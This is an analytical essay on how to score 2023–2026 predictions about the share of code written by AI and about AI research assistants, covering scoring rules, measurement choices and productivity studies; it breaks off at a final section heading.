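# Scoring predictions about AI-written code and AI research assistants, 2023–2026

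## What was predicted, and how a public remark is scored

Between 2023 and 2026, executives and researchers at AI companies publicly predicted how soon AI would write most software and take on parts of scientific research. Some predictions concern code share, the fraction of a stated body of code that AI writes. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Other predictions concern AI that can do a software engineer's job. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, said that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI able to do the work of a mid-level engineer (Fortune, 2025). A third group concerns research assistants. In October 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI,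 announced the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

All three dates have passed. The main reason to go back to these predictions is that the same people have made much larger ones whose dates have not. At the March 2025 event, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. That same month, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, in a passage that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, quotes at length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's date for a full automated AI researcher.

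A record on short forecasts is an imperfect guide to long ones, since someone could misjudge the next six months of office practice and still be right about the decade. But Amodei bases his long forecast on extrapolating past trends. He told the Council that the exponential trends that had pointed in 2019 to useful coding models would, if they continued, lead to the Nobel-level systems. If this reasoning predicts events too early or too late when the deadlines are near, it may do the same when they are distant.

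### From autocomplete to agents

In 2023 an AI coding assistant was mostly a form of autocomplete. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected them. Chat models could also turn a short request into a working fragment of code, which the programmer then pasted in and repaired. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, edits files across a project, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, over many steps and with little supervision.

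Agents came into wide use in 2025. The scenario AI 2027 predicted that coding systems that year would look less like assistants and more like employees who take instructions and make substantial changes alone. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, rates this description as fairly accurate. It cites Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, which by September 2025 was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Agent use inside AI companies had grown further by mid-August 2026, when OpenAI's research organization was, by OpenAI's own count, using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

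The change matters for scoring because an autocomplete tool can supply much of a program's text while a person makes every decision. The same percentage of AI-written lines can therefore reflect very different amounts of automation. When Zuckerberg predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write most of the code for some of Meta's internal efforts, he added that he did not mean autocomplete. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series in which she collects and grades forecasts, includes the remark.

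### Forecasts, targets and possibilities

Scoring starts with the original words and their date. Amodei made two claims at the Council, one stronger than the other. He thought the 90 percent figure would arrive in three to six months, but said only that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code. Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" correctly in its article but dropped it from the photo caption, which reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. Scoring him from the caption would penalize him for a forecast he never made. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* also criticizes this misreading, though the post is otherwise quite critical of him.

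"I think we'll be there" is a forecast of what the speaker expects, while "we may be" only states a possibility and commits the speaker to much less. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, was even less committal when he said it was possible that most developers would not be coding in 24 months "or some amount of time", adding that he could not predict exactly when, as Windows Central reported. He gave neither a likelihood nor a fixed date, so no outcome could prove him wrong, and it makes sense to record such a remark without scoring it. If a stated possibility does have a date, a scorer can treat it as a weak forecast of perhaps 25 or 30 percent, but the resulting score is not very informative.

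A target is a goal that a company sets for itself without necessarily expecting to reach it. Altman presented the research intern as a target. Engadget quotes him calling it "plausible" for September 2026, and he also warned that the company might fail at the goal entirely. A miss would have shown that OpenAI fell short of its plans, but not that its leaders had forecast badly, because nobody outside knows what odds they privately gave. A company can also put staff and computing power into reaching its target, and it often judges for itself whether it has succeeded. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements".

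### Fixing the test before looking at the outcome

A resolution criterion is the written test for whether a prediction came true. Prediction platforms write one for every question, but executives on stage almost never do, so the scorer has to write it. The criterion has to specify whose work the prediction covers (its scope), what to measure, and the deadline.

Redwood Research's treatment of the 90 percent forecast is a good model. Amodei spoke of "the code" without saying whose. Redwood took him to mean code at Anthropic, called this the charitable choice, and noted that the forecast looks substantially worse if he meant all professional software. It chose lines of merged code as the measure, meaning code that a team accepts into a codebase which other people use or which may go into a product. This excludes scripts that someone runs once and throws away, and text that models generate during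 their own training. It includes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, provided it is the sort of thing a human employee might have written. Redwood set the deadline at six months after the remark, the latest date in Amodei's range.

Any one of these choices can reverse the verdict, so the scorer has to make them before looking at the result. A scorer who already knows the numbers can favor the prediction by picking the team with the highest share, or count against it by including banks and hospitals worldwide. Redwood wrote its test about a month after the deadline, which is normal for remarks of this kind. A partial remedy is to ask what listeners would have understood at the time. Redwood did this when it set aside a count that includes run-once scripts, because it thought most people would not take Amodei to mean that.

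Writing the test early is better still. In late 2025, Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. It turned Anthropic's description into three abilities: running AI research with virtually no human help, doing nearly all of the remote scientific work at any given company in most relevant fields, and doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood will count the forecast as false if AI systems obviously have none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. It invited corrections from anyone who thought it had misread the forecast.

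Vague terms make this step difficult. Taylor observes that "AGI", artificial general intelligence, gets less useful as a term the longer people argue about it, and her grades support this. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Taylor could only grade this "mostly false", because current systems are brilliant at some things and poor at others. The programmer Victor Taelin also predicted AGI by the end of 2025, but he defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) as well as he does, so Taylor could mark his prediction false.

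### Putting a number on words

Only one of the twelve predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded came with a numerical probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, that year, but none did. Anyone who wants to score the other eleven predictions as more than right or wrong has to supply a probability for each.

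The wording of a prediction is a rough guide to how likely the speaker thought it was. Redwood Research reads "we expect" as more than 50 percent and "could" as a lower probability, perhaps above 25 percent. Anthropic has used both kinds of wording about early 2027, so Redwood settled on about 50 percent. By the same reasoning, Zuckerberg's "probably" must mean more than 50 percent, but it doesn't show whether he meant 55 or 85.

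A range of dates gives a scorer slightly more information. For "three to six months", Redwood Research supposed that Amodei's median was the midpoint, four and a half months. That places half of his probability before the midpoint and some more between the midpoint and month six, and Redwood put the total by month six at around 65 percent. This figure is a judgment, and others are defensible. A speaker who offers a range may feel nearly certain that the truth lies inside it, in which case the figure for month six would be 90 percent or higher. A scorer should give readers the number, the reason for it, and some idea of how the result would change if the number were wrong.

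### The Brier score and the log score

Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = log₂ *p* if the event happened, and log₂(1 − *p*) if it did not

The Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, so lower is better. Someone who says 50 percent to everything gets 0.25 every time. The log score is 0 at best and otherwise negative, and with logarithms in base 2 the differences between forecasters come out in bits. The Brier score has its origin in meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters had argued over verification for more than half a century, in good part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Both scores are now in everyday use: the forecasting site Good Judgment Open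 uses Brier's and its competitor Metaculus uses the logarithm, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). (Some authors add up the squared error for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so Brier scores from different places are not always on one scale.)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives an event a 65 percent chance of happening by December, a sceptic gives it 20 percent, and it doesn't happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42, and the sceptic's is 0.20², or 0.04. On the log score, the forecaster gets log₂ 0.35, or −1.51, and the sceptic gets log₂ 0.80, or −0.32, a gap of about 1.2 bits in the sceptic's favor.

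The sceptic gave 80 percent to what actually happened and the forecaster gave it 35 percent. That is a ratio of about 2.3 to 1, and its base-2 logarithm is the gap of 1.2 bits. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about 70 to 30, a modest shift. If the event had happened, the gap would have been 1.7 bits in the forecaster's favour, because the sceptic's probability was further from 50 percent.

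| Probability given | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | −0.62 | −1.51 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | −0.07 | −4.32 |

The table also shows how much the result depends on the probability a scorer assigns to someone's words. If the forecaster's phrase meant 80 percent, the sceptic's lead grows from 1.2 bits to 2, and if it meant 95 percent, the lead is 4 bits. The log score has no floor, so a forecaster who gives 100 percent to something that fails to happen gets minus infinity. Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure", as Taylor records. Taken literally, "for sure" means 100 percent, and a single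 miss would give him a score that no later successes could offset. It seems more reasonable to cap such phrases at 95 or 99 percent and to state the cap.

Squaring the error or taking a logarithm is more complicated than using the plain distance between *p* and *o*, but it makes the scoring rule strictly proper, which means that a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating the probability she really holds. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. Suppose she believes *q* and announces *p*. Her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. With plain distance, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which falls steadily as *p* rises whenever *q* is above one half, so a forecaster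 who believes 65 percent would do best to announce 100.

The guarantee only helps with people who know they will be scored. Executives on a stage or a podcast mostly do not, and they may gain from sounding bold whatever they believe. Their retrospective scores therefore measure the quality of their public statements, which is not quite the same as the quality of their private judgment.

The press usually judges predictions as right or wrong, which is a scoring rule that Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score. It is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent for the same event get the same score. The rule is coarse, but it may be the only one available for remarks too vague to be given a number.

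### More than one reading

Often two or three resolution criteria are reasonable but give different results. If the invented event happened only inside the forecaster's own company, the 65 percent forecast scores 0.12 on the company reading and 0.42 on the industry reading. Averaging them gives 0.27, which is not the score under either reading. A report should give both scores and say which reading fits the original remark better. It should also allow that the probability may differ between readings, since someone who says 65 percent about their own company might have said 30 percent about the whole industry.

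### Scoring a date by its delay

Many of these predictions are about when something will happen. A yes-or-no test at the deadline loses information because it scores a prediction the same whether the event came three weeks late or never came. The alternative is to wait for the event and count how many months early or late it was.

A bare date and a full set of probabilities can be scored on the same scale, in months. For forecasts of a quantity, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. When the quantity is a date, each threshold is a deadline. If someone says flatly that a thing will happen in month 6 and it happens in month 12, the forecaster was certain and wrong at every deadline between those months, for a Brier score of 1, and right at every other deadline, for a score of 0. The total is 6 months,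 which equals the delay. Someone who had split the odds evenly between month 6 and month 12 would have had a Brier score of 0.25 across those six months, for a total of 1.5 months.

A six-month delay is a bigger miss for a six-month forecast than for a ten-year one, and dividing the forecast time by the actual time accounts for this. AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 this way in early 2026 and found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event due in 12 months takes about 18 and a half. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which at 65 percent of the speed would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65 percent figure depends on the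 averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category and got 58 to 66 percent, whereas weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 and a median of 84. The group published both sets of figures and explained its preference.

One drawback of scoring by delay is that the scorer has only a lower bound, such as "at least nine months late," until the event happens.

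### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70 percent of the things she calls 70 percent likely do happen. A single forecast therefore cannot be well or badly calibrated unless the forecaster claimed certainty. A perfectly calibrated person who says 65 percent will be wrong 35 percent of the time, so an onlooker learns very little from one miss. Even ten forecasts do not settle much. If all ten are independent and at 65 percent, a perfectly calibrated person will still see four or fewer come true about one time in ten.

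The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An executive who overestimates the speed of AI progress will tend to miss on code share, autonomous engineers and research assistants together, so three misses may be closer to one mistake than to three. Selection also makes misses in the same direction more likely. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated progress, and she warned that people who make striking predictions about the near future are disproportionately those who expect a lot of progress. A forecaster who always quotes the long-run average can be calibrated but unhelpful, which is why Gneiting and Raftery pair calibration with sharpness, or how concentrated a forecast's probabilities are on particular outcomes. They add that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same questions. An average score of 0.30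 on hard questions may reflect more skill than 0.15 on easy ones.

The fairest comparison scores two forecasters on the same question with the same test, which the early-2027 forecast will allow. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by then at around 6 percent, and it attributes a forecast of about 50 percent to Anthropic. Redwood will lead by about 0.9 bits if the systems do not arrive by then, and Anthropic will lead by about 3 bits if they do. Redwood's lead would be smaller than the one in the invented example because events given a 50 percent chance often don't happen.

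## Measuring the share of code written by AI

Companies usually publish the share of their code written by AI without saying which code they counted or how they decided that AI had written it. Two people counting honestly at the same company in the same month can get 50 percent and 90 percent, so a forecast like Amodei's can look badly wrong or nearly right depending on which count is used.

### What to count

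The smallest unit in use is the character. If a programmer types ten characters and accepts an autocomplete suggestion of thirty, AI has written 75 percent of the characters. Lines are a more common unit, because version-control software, which keeps a project's history, tracks the lines each change adds or removes. Programmers save related edits together in a commit, with a short description. They then usually open a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared codebase after review. Outside researchers often count commits or pull requests because anyone can see them on public projects. Another possible unit is the function, a named block of code that carries out one operation.

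Measuring AI's share in larger units, such as pull requests, hides differences in their size. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software company where the median AI-labelled pull request changed 66 lines and the median for the others was 41. If those medians were means, a company where AI wrote half of the pull requests would report an AI share of 50 percent by pull requests and 62 percent by lines.

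The body of code usually matters more than the unit. AI probably writes a larger share of one-off scripts and abandoned experiments than of merged code, since such material is cheap to generate and nobody has to maintain it. Take an invented research team and one month of its work:

| Body of code | Lines | Lines written by AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged code | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
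| One-off scripts and experiments | 45,000 | 44,000 | 98% |
| Everything | 55,000 | 49,000 | 89% |

Both 50 and 89 percent are correct figures for this team's share of AI-written code, and Redwood Research's October 2025 estimate for Anthropic had a roughly similar gap. The size of the gap depends mostly on how much throwaway code there is. If AI wrote half of a team's merged code and all of its throwaway code, the team would need at least four lines of throwaway code for each merged line to reach 90 percent overall.

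Some files are generated by ordinary programs rather than by people or AI models, such as lists of the exact library versions a project uses or code translated from a specification by fixed rules. These files can be very long. Including them in the total lowers AI's share, but a company that counted everything its staff did not type as AI-written would raise it.

AI's share also depends on whether the percentage refers to new code or to a company's whole codebase. The company that He and colleagues studied grew its codebase from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. If AI had written all the added code and nobody had replaced any old code, AI's share would be 100 percent of the added code but only 38 percent of the whole codebase.

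A company-wide figure can depend on whether it is averaged over teams or over lines of code. Suppose one team merges 80,000 lines a month and AI writes 90 percent of them, while two other teams merge 10,000 lines each and AI writes 30 percent. The average over teams is 50 percent, but AI writes 78 percent of all the lines. An executive could also truthfully say that AI writes 90 percent of the code on one team, and a listener could easily mistake that for the company's figure.

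### Deciding who wrote a line

Attribution, the rule for deciding whether AI or a person wrote a piece of code, can rely on the coding tool's logs, labels attached to the finished work, or software that estimates authorship from the code itself.

A tool's logs record what it suggested and what the programmer accepted. They leave out code copied from a chatbot in another window, and on their own they don't show what happened to a suggestion later. Suppose a programmer accepts 40 lines from an AI tool, deletes 10 of them, rewrites another 10 by hand and commits the result. Based on the log, AI wrote 40 of the 50 lines produced, or 80 percent. In the committed version, AI wrote 20 of the 30 lines, or 67 percent. If the tool adds itself to the commit as a co-author, a measure based on commits will count 100 percent as AI-written. Companies seldom say how they treat such edits, and the choice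 matters most where programmers heavily edit AI output.

Labels are the main evidence available to outsiders, but they miss much of the code written by AI. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history) for traces of AI agents. They looked for agents' own accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags on authors' names, and configuration files that particular tools read. Together, these methods found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching by the agent's account, the signal most adoption studies use, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent.

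Even the combined count is only a lower bound, since some tools leave almost no trace in commits. GitHub Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects in an earlier snapshot, but its signature appeared in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits, and the Cursor editor left no signature. Which tools researchers find also depends on where they look. OpenAI's Codex is the largest agent by pull requests but nearly absent from commits, while the reverse is true of Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus calculate that a census of pull requests therefore misses 79 percent of the Claude Code adopters that show up in commits.

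A company can measure the share better by labelling its own AI-written code, but outsiders then have to trust the labels. He and colleagues used their company's "created-by-ai" label on pull requests, but they could not observe how the company applied it. They based their main estimates on tool logs instead.

A classifier is a program that has learned to tell AI-written code from human code by its style. It needs no cooperation from the tool or the programmer, but it makes mistakes in both directions. If AI's true share is *s*, and the classifier flags a fraction *t* of AI-written code and a fraction *f* of human code, then

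reported share = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI code and wrongly flags 5 percent of human code. When the true share of AI code is 30 percent, it flags 30.5 percent of all code, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. When the true share is 2 percent, it flags 6.7 percent, and when the true share is 80 percent, it flags 73 percent. Researchers who know both error rates can calculate the true share from the flagged share. But the error rates come from test data, and they may be different for real code that people and AI wrote together, or for code from models newer than those in the test.

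### What Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have published

Google has published two figures from 2024 that differ by a factor of two. In June of that year Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that AI autocomplete was completing 50 percent of code characters. They gave the definition:

share = accepted AI characters ÷ (manually typed characters + accepted AI characters)

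The denominator of the 50 percent figure excludes characters that programmers copy and paste. Four months later, in October 2024, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai put the AI share of new code at 25 percent. Google's autocomplete is unlikely to have become half as useful in that time, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Typed characters and accepted AI suggestions may make up only about half of all new code at Google, with programmers pasting the rest or generating it with ordinary tools. AI's share of all new code would then be half of that half, or 25 percent. This is a guess, and other differences in the denominator could produce the same result.

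Later Google figures appear to continue Pichai's series. 9to5Google's *Google issues company-wide AI coding guidance to software engineers* quotes him as saying "over 30%" in April 2025, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives 50 percent for fall 2025 and 75 percent for April 2026. Google therefore reached 50 percent in mid-2024 on one measure and more than a year later on the other. A forecast that AI would write half of the code at a large company by the end of 2024 could be scored right or wrong using official Google figures, depending on the measure chosen.

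The Decoder describes the 75 percent as new code that AI generates and human developers then review, but doesn't give a unit. Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* defines the earlier milestone more strictly, as code that passes review and that nobody rolls back. Roo Code sells a coding agent, so its blog is weak evidence of how Google counts. The series is probably a better guide to the trend than to the level, and it is a good guide to the trend only if Google kept the same definition while its engineers moved from autocomplete to agents.

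Microsoft's figure is vaguer. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, chief executive Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in some projects. This is not a company average, and a scorer can't know how Microsoft chose the projects or how much of the code AI wrote in the others. It is also unclear whether he meant new code or all the code in those projects.

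Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90 percent or more of the company's code, but a footnote explains that their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The figure of more than 80 percent is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company calls this measure more conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that people did not write by hand either.

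People therefore wrote less than 20 percent of the merged lines, though Anthropic does not say how much less. A measured share of exactly 80 percent for Claude would rise to 90 percent if the attribution system had missed Claude's authorship of half the remaining lines. It would also rise to about 90 percent if about 11 of the remaining 20 points were auto-generated material that the scorer removed from the count, since 80 is 90 percent of 89. A combination of the two could have the same effect. The footnote does not establish that any of this happened, so a careful scorer would use "more than 80 percent" for merged code.

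| Company and date | Share | Unit | Body of code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, June 2024 | 50% | Characters | Typed or accepted from AI suggestions, without pasted text |
| Google, October 2024 | 25% | None given | New code |
| Google, April 2025 | Over 30% | None given | Code at Google |
| Google, fall 2025 | 50% | None given | New code |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | None given | New code, which people review |
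| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | None given | Some projects |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines | Code merged to production |
| Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | None given | Includes scripts and experimental code |

Only two of these rows include a unit and make clear which code was measured, and their units differ. The table therefore cannot show whether AI writes a larger share of the code at Anthropic than at Google.

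### Independent estimates

The most ambitious outside measurement, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), uses a classifier trained on Python functions. The human examples were mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To get AI examples that did the same jobs, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Without this pairing, the classifier might have learned to tell tasks apart instead of telling AI code from human code.

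The classifier scored 0.964 for area under the ROC curve on functions that were not in its training data. Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's about 96 percent of the time. The team then ran it on 31 million functions that people had contributed to public GitHub projects from 2019 through 2024. The sample included all the American users they could identify and 2,000 users per quarter from each of five other countries.

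By December 2024 the estimated AI share was 30.1 percent in the United States, between 21 and 25 percent in Germany, France and India, 15.4 percent in Russia and 11.7 percent in China. Daniotti and colleagues revised the American figure to 29 percent in the version *Science* published in 2026, based on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers.

This is good evidence that AI was writing a substantial minority of open-source Python by the end of 2024, and that no country in the sample was near 90 percent. It is weaker evidence about professional software in general, because the study leaves out private company code and every other programming language, and the preprint's data end before agents came into wide use. Each test function was also written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, whereas a function written with autocomplete is a mixture. The preprint notes that its 30 percent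 is close to what Microsoft and Google claimed for themselves. I would not read much into the match, because Google's own measure, which counts characters, had reached 50 percent six months before the end of the study.

For 2026, outsiders have to rely mainly on labels. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the second quarter of 2026, it could trace AI use in 17 percent of pull requests. The paper presents this figure as a minimum, and its other results suggest that the true share is well above it. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183 percent more code than in early 2024, when the same detection methods found no AI use. The median increase was only slightly higher, at 202 percent, among regular contributors with traceable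 AI use. The most likely reason for the small difference is that many of the others were using AI without leaving a trace, although the sample favors people who stayed active throughout and whose output may have grown for other reasons.

The highest independent figure comes from a single company studied by He and colleagues, where the share of pull requests with the AI label rose from near zero to about 90 percent by April 2026. A software company outside the AI laboratories therefore did reach a 90 percent share, measured by pull requests, about a year after Amodei's forecast. Conditions there were unusually favorable, since the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and its technology chief had told engineers to double their output, so the figure is a poor guide to the average employer.

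### From share to volume

Published figures for AI's share of code can be checked for consistency with figures for the total amount of code. If people write as much code as they did before AI, and AI's code is added to theirs, the human part of the new total equals the old total. When AI's share is *s*, the human part is 1 − *s* of the new total, so the new total is 1/(1 − *s*) times the old one.

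If engineers still write as much code themselves as before, an AI share of 50 percent means twice as much code in total, 75 percent means four times, 80 percent five times and 90 percent ten times. Google's 75 percent could mean that its engineers produce four times as much code as they used to or that they write less of it themselves, and the percentage alone does not show which.

More generally, if the total has grown by a factor *T*, people now write *T* × (1 − *s*) times as much as before. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It attributes at least 80 percent of lines to Claude, so the rest comes to at most 8 × 0.2, or 1.6 times the 2024 amount.

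On these numbers, the code not credited to Claude may have grown by as much as 60 percent per engineer. This is surprising because Anthropic describes engineers who now direct and review code "rather than typing it themselves", and quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months.

The simplest explanation is that Claude's true share is well above 80 percent. At 87.5 percent, the amount of code not written by Claude would be the same as in 2024, and at 95 percent it would be 40 percent of the 2024 amount. Anthropic says that Claude's share is "more than" 80 percent and that the attribution system misses some of its code, so a higher true share is quite plausible. Auto-generated files could also account for part of the remainder, because a project that grows quickly tends to produce more of them. Engineers may also be writing more by hand than before, perhaps because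 Claude has taken over slower work such as debugging.

Part of the puzzle may arise because the eightfold increase is for the typical engineer, while the 80 percent covers all merged code. If a few heavy users of Claude merge an outsized share of the lines, the typical engineer's AI share could be below 80 percent, and the unattributed remainder would then be larger than 1.6. Anthropic also gives two baselines for the eightfold figure, 2024 in the detailed discussion and 2021–2025 in the introduction. The difference matters because output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

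At the company studied by He and colleagues, developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025, when few carried the AI label, and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent did. If developers had kept up their earlier output without AI, a 90 percent share would have meant ten times as many pull requests, but the total was 2.09 times as high. That leaves about 4 unlabelled pull requests per developer per month, a fifth of the earlier number, so AI was mostly replacing work that developers used to do by hand.

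### Why share does not give uplift

Uplift is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than they would be without it. A 90 percent code share does not imply a tenfold uplift, even though programmers write only a tenth of the code themselves. AI may be writing code that programmers would otherwise have typed, as it mostly was at this company, or the added code may be worth less than the old code. Redwood Research made the second point in 2025, when it guessed that a 90 percent share at Anthropic would go with an uplift of less than two, because AI lets people easily generate large amounts of low-value code.

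Anthropic warns that its eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, in part because developers can overestimate their own gains. That caution is reasonable, since a 2025 trial by METR, an AI evaluation organization, found that experienced developers were 19 percent slower with AI.

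Daniotti and colleagues' results also suggest that the share of code written by AI doesn't track how much AI raises productivity. In the preprint, programmers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41 percent of their code, and the most experienced used it for 28 percent. But Complexity Science Hub, the institute where several of the researchers work, reports in its summary of the published version that experienced developers became more productive while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. The average gain in output was 3.6 percent, with AI writing 29 percent of the code.

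He and colleagues have better data on what happens when AI writes a high share of the code. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer doubled, but that raw comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's contribution, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

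This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet started gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither of which was significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice, because they attribute much of the later growth to the passage of time. Even with the higher figure, a code share of about 90 percent came with roughly 50 percent more pull requests.

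More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more productivity. The number per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The rate at which the company undid changes did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the study did not measure how useful the extra code was.

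Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed AI's effect beyond the writing of code to the release of finished software. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on how more than 100,000 developers used its tools. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

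| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If these developers had gone on writing as much by hand as before, a 17.3-fold increase in lines would mean that AI was writing 94 percent of their code. Releases rose by 30 percent. The study averages each developer's percentage change, so large jumps by occasional programmers pull up the figure for lines. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100 percent gain, while going from 100 to 110 counts as 10 percent. The estimate for releases also comes from a smaller group, those who had released something in the weeks before adoption. But the decline from one row to the next is far too large for these details to explain, and it also appears with the older tools. Autocomplete alone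 raised lines by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favor is a bottleneck. Code has to pass through review, integration and decisions about what to release, and people still do much of that work. In their model, if the amount of code arriving at a stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort there stays the same, the output of that stage grows by

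[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly the stage's output responds to the amount of incoming code, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *σ* is how easily more code can substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes substitution difficult and gives *ρ* = −3. If *θ* is one half, eight times as much code raises the stage's output by only 26 percent. An unlimited amount of code would also raise it by 26 percent, after rounding, because the reviewers are already fully occupied.

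The economist Charles Jones has a simpler bound, which Demirer and colleagues' model includes as a special case. If AI fully automates tasks that account for a fraction *s* of spending, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. This is the same formula as the one for volume, except that *s* is a share of cost instead of lines. If writing code makes up 30 percent of the cost of producing software, automating all of it raises output by at most 43 percent, even though AI's code share is 100 percent. Converting a code share to an uplift would require knowing how engineers divide their time, and none of the companies' published shares includes that information.

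Demirer and colleagues also tracked the release and use of new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, but the researchers could not tell which from their data.

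## Scoring the forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

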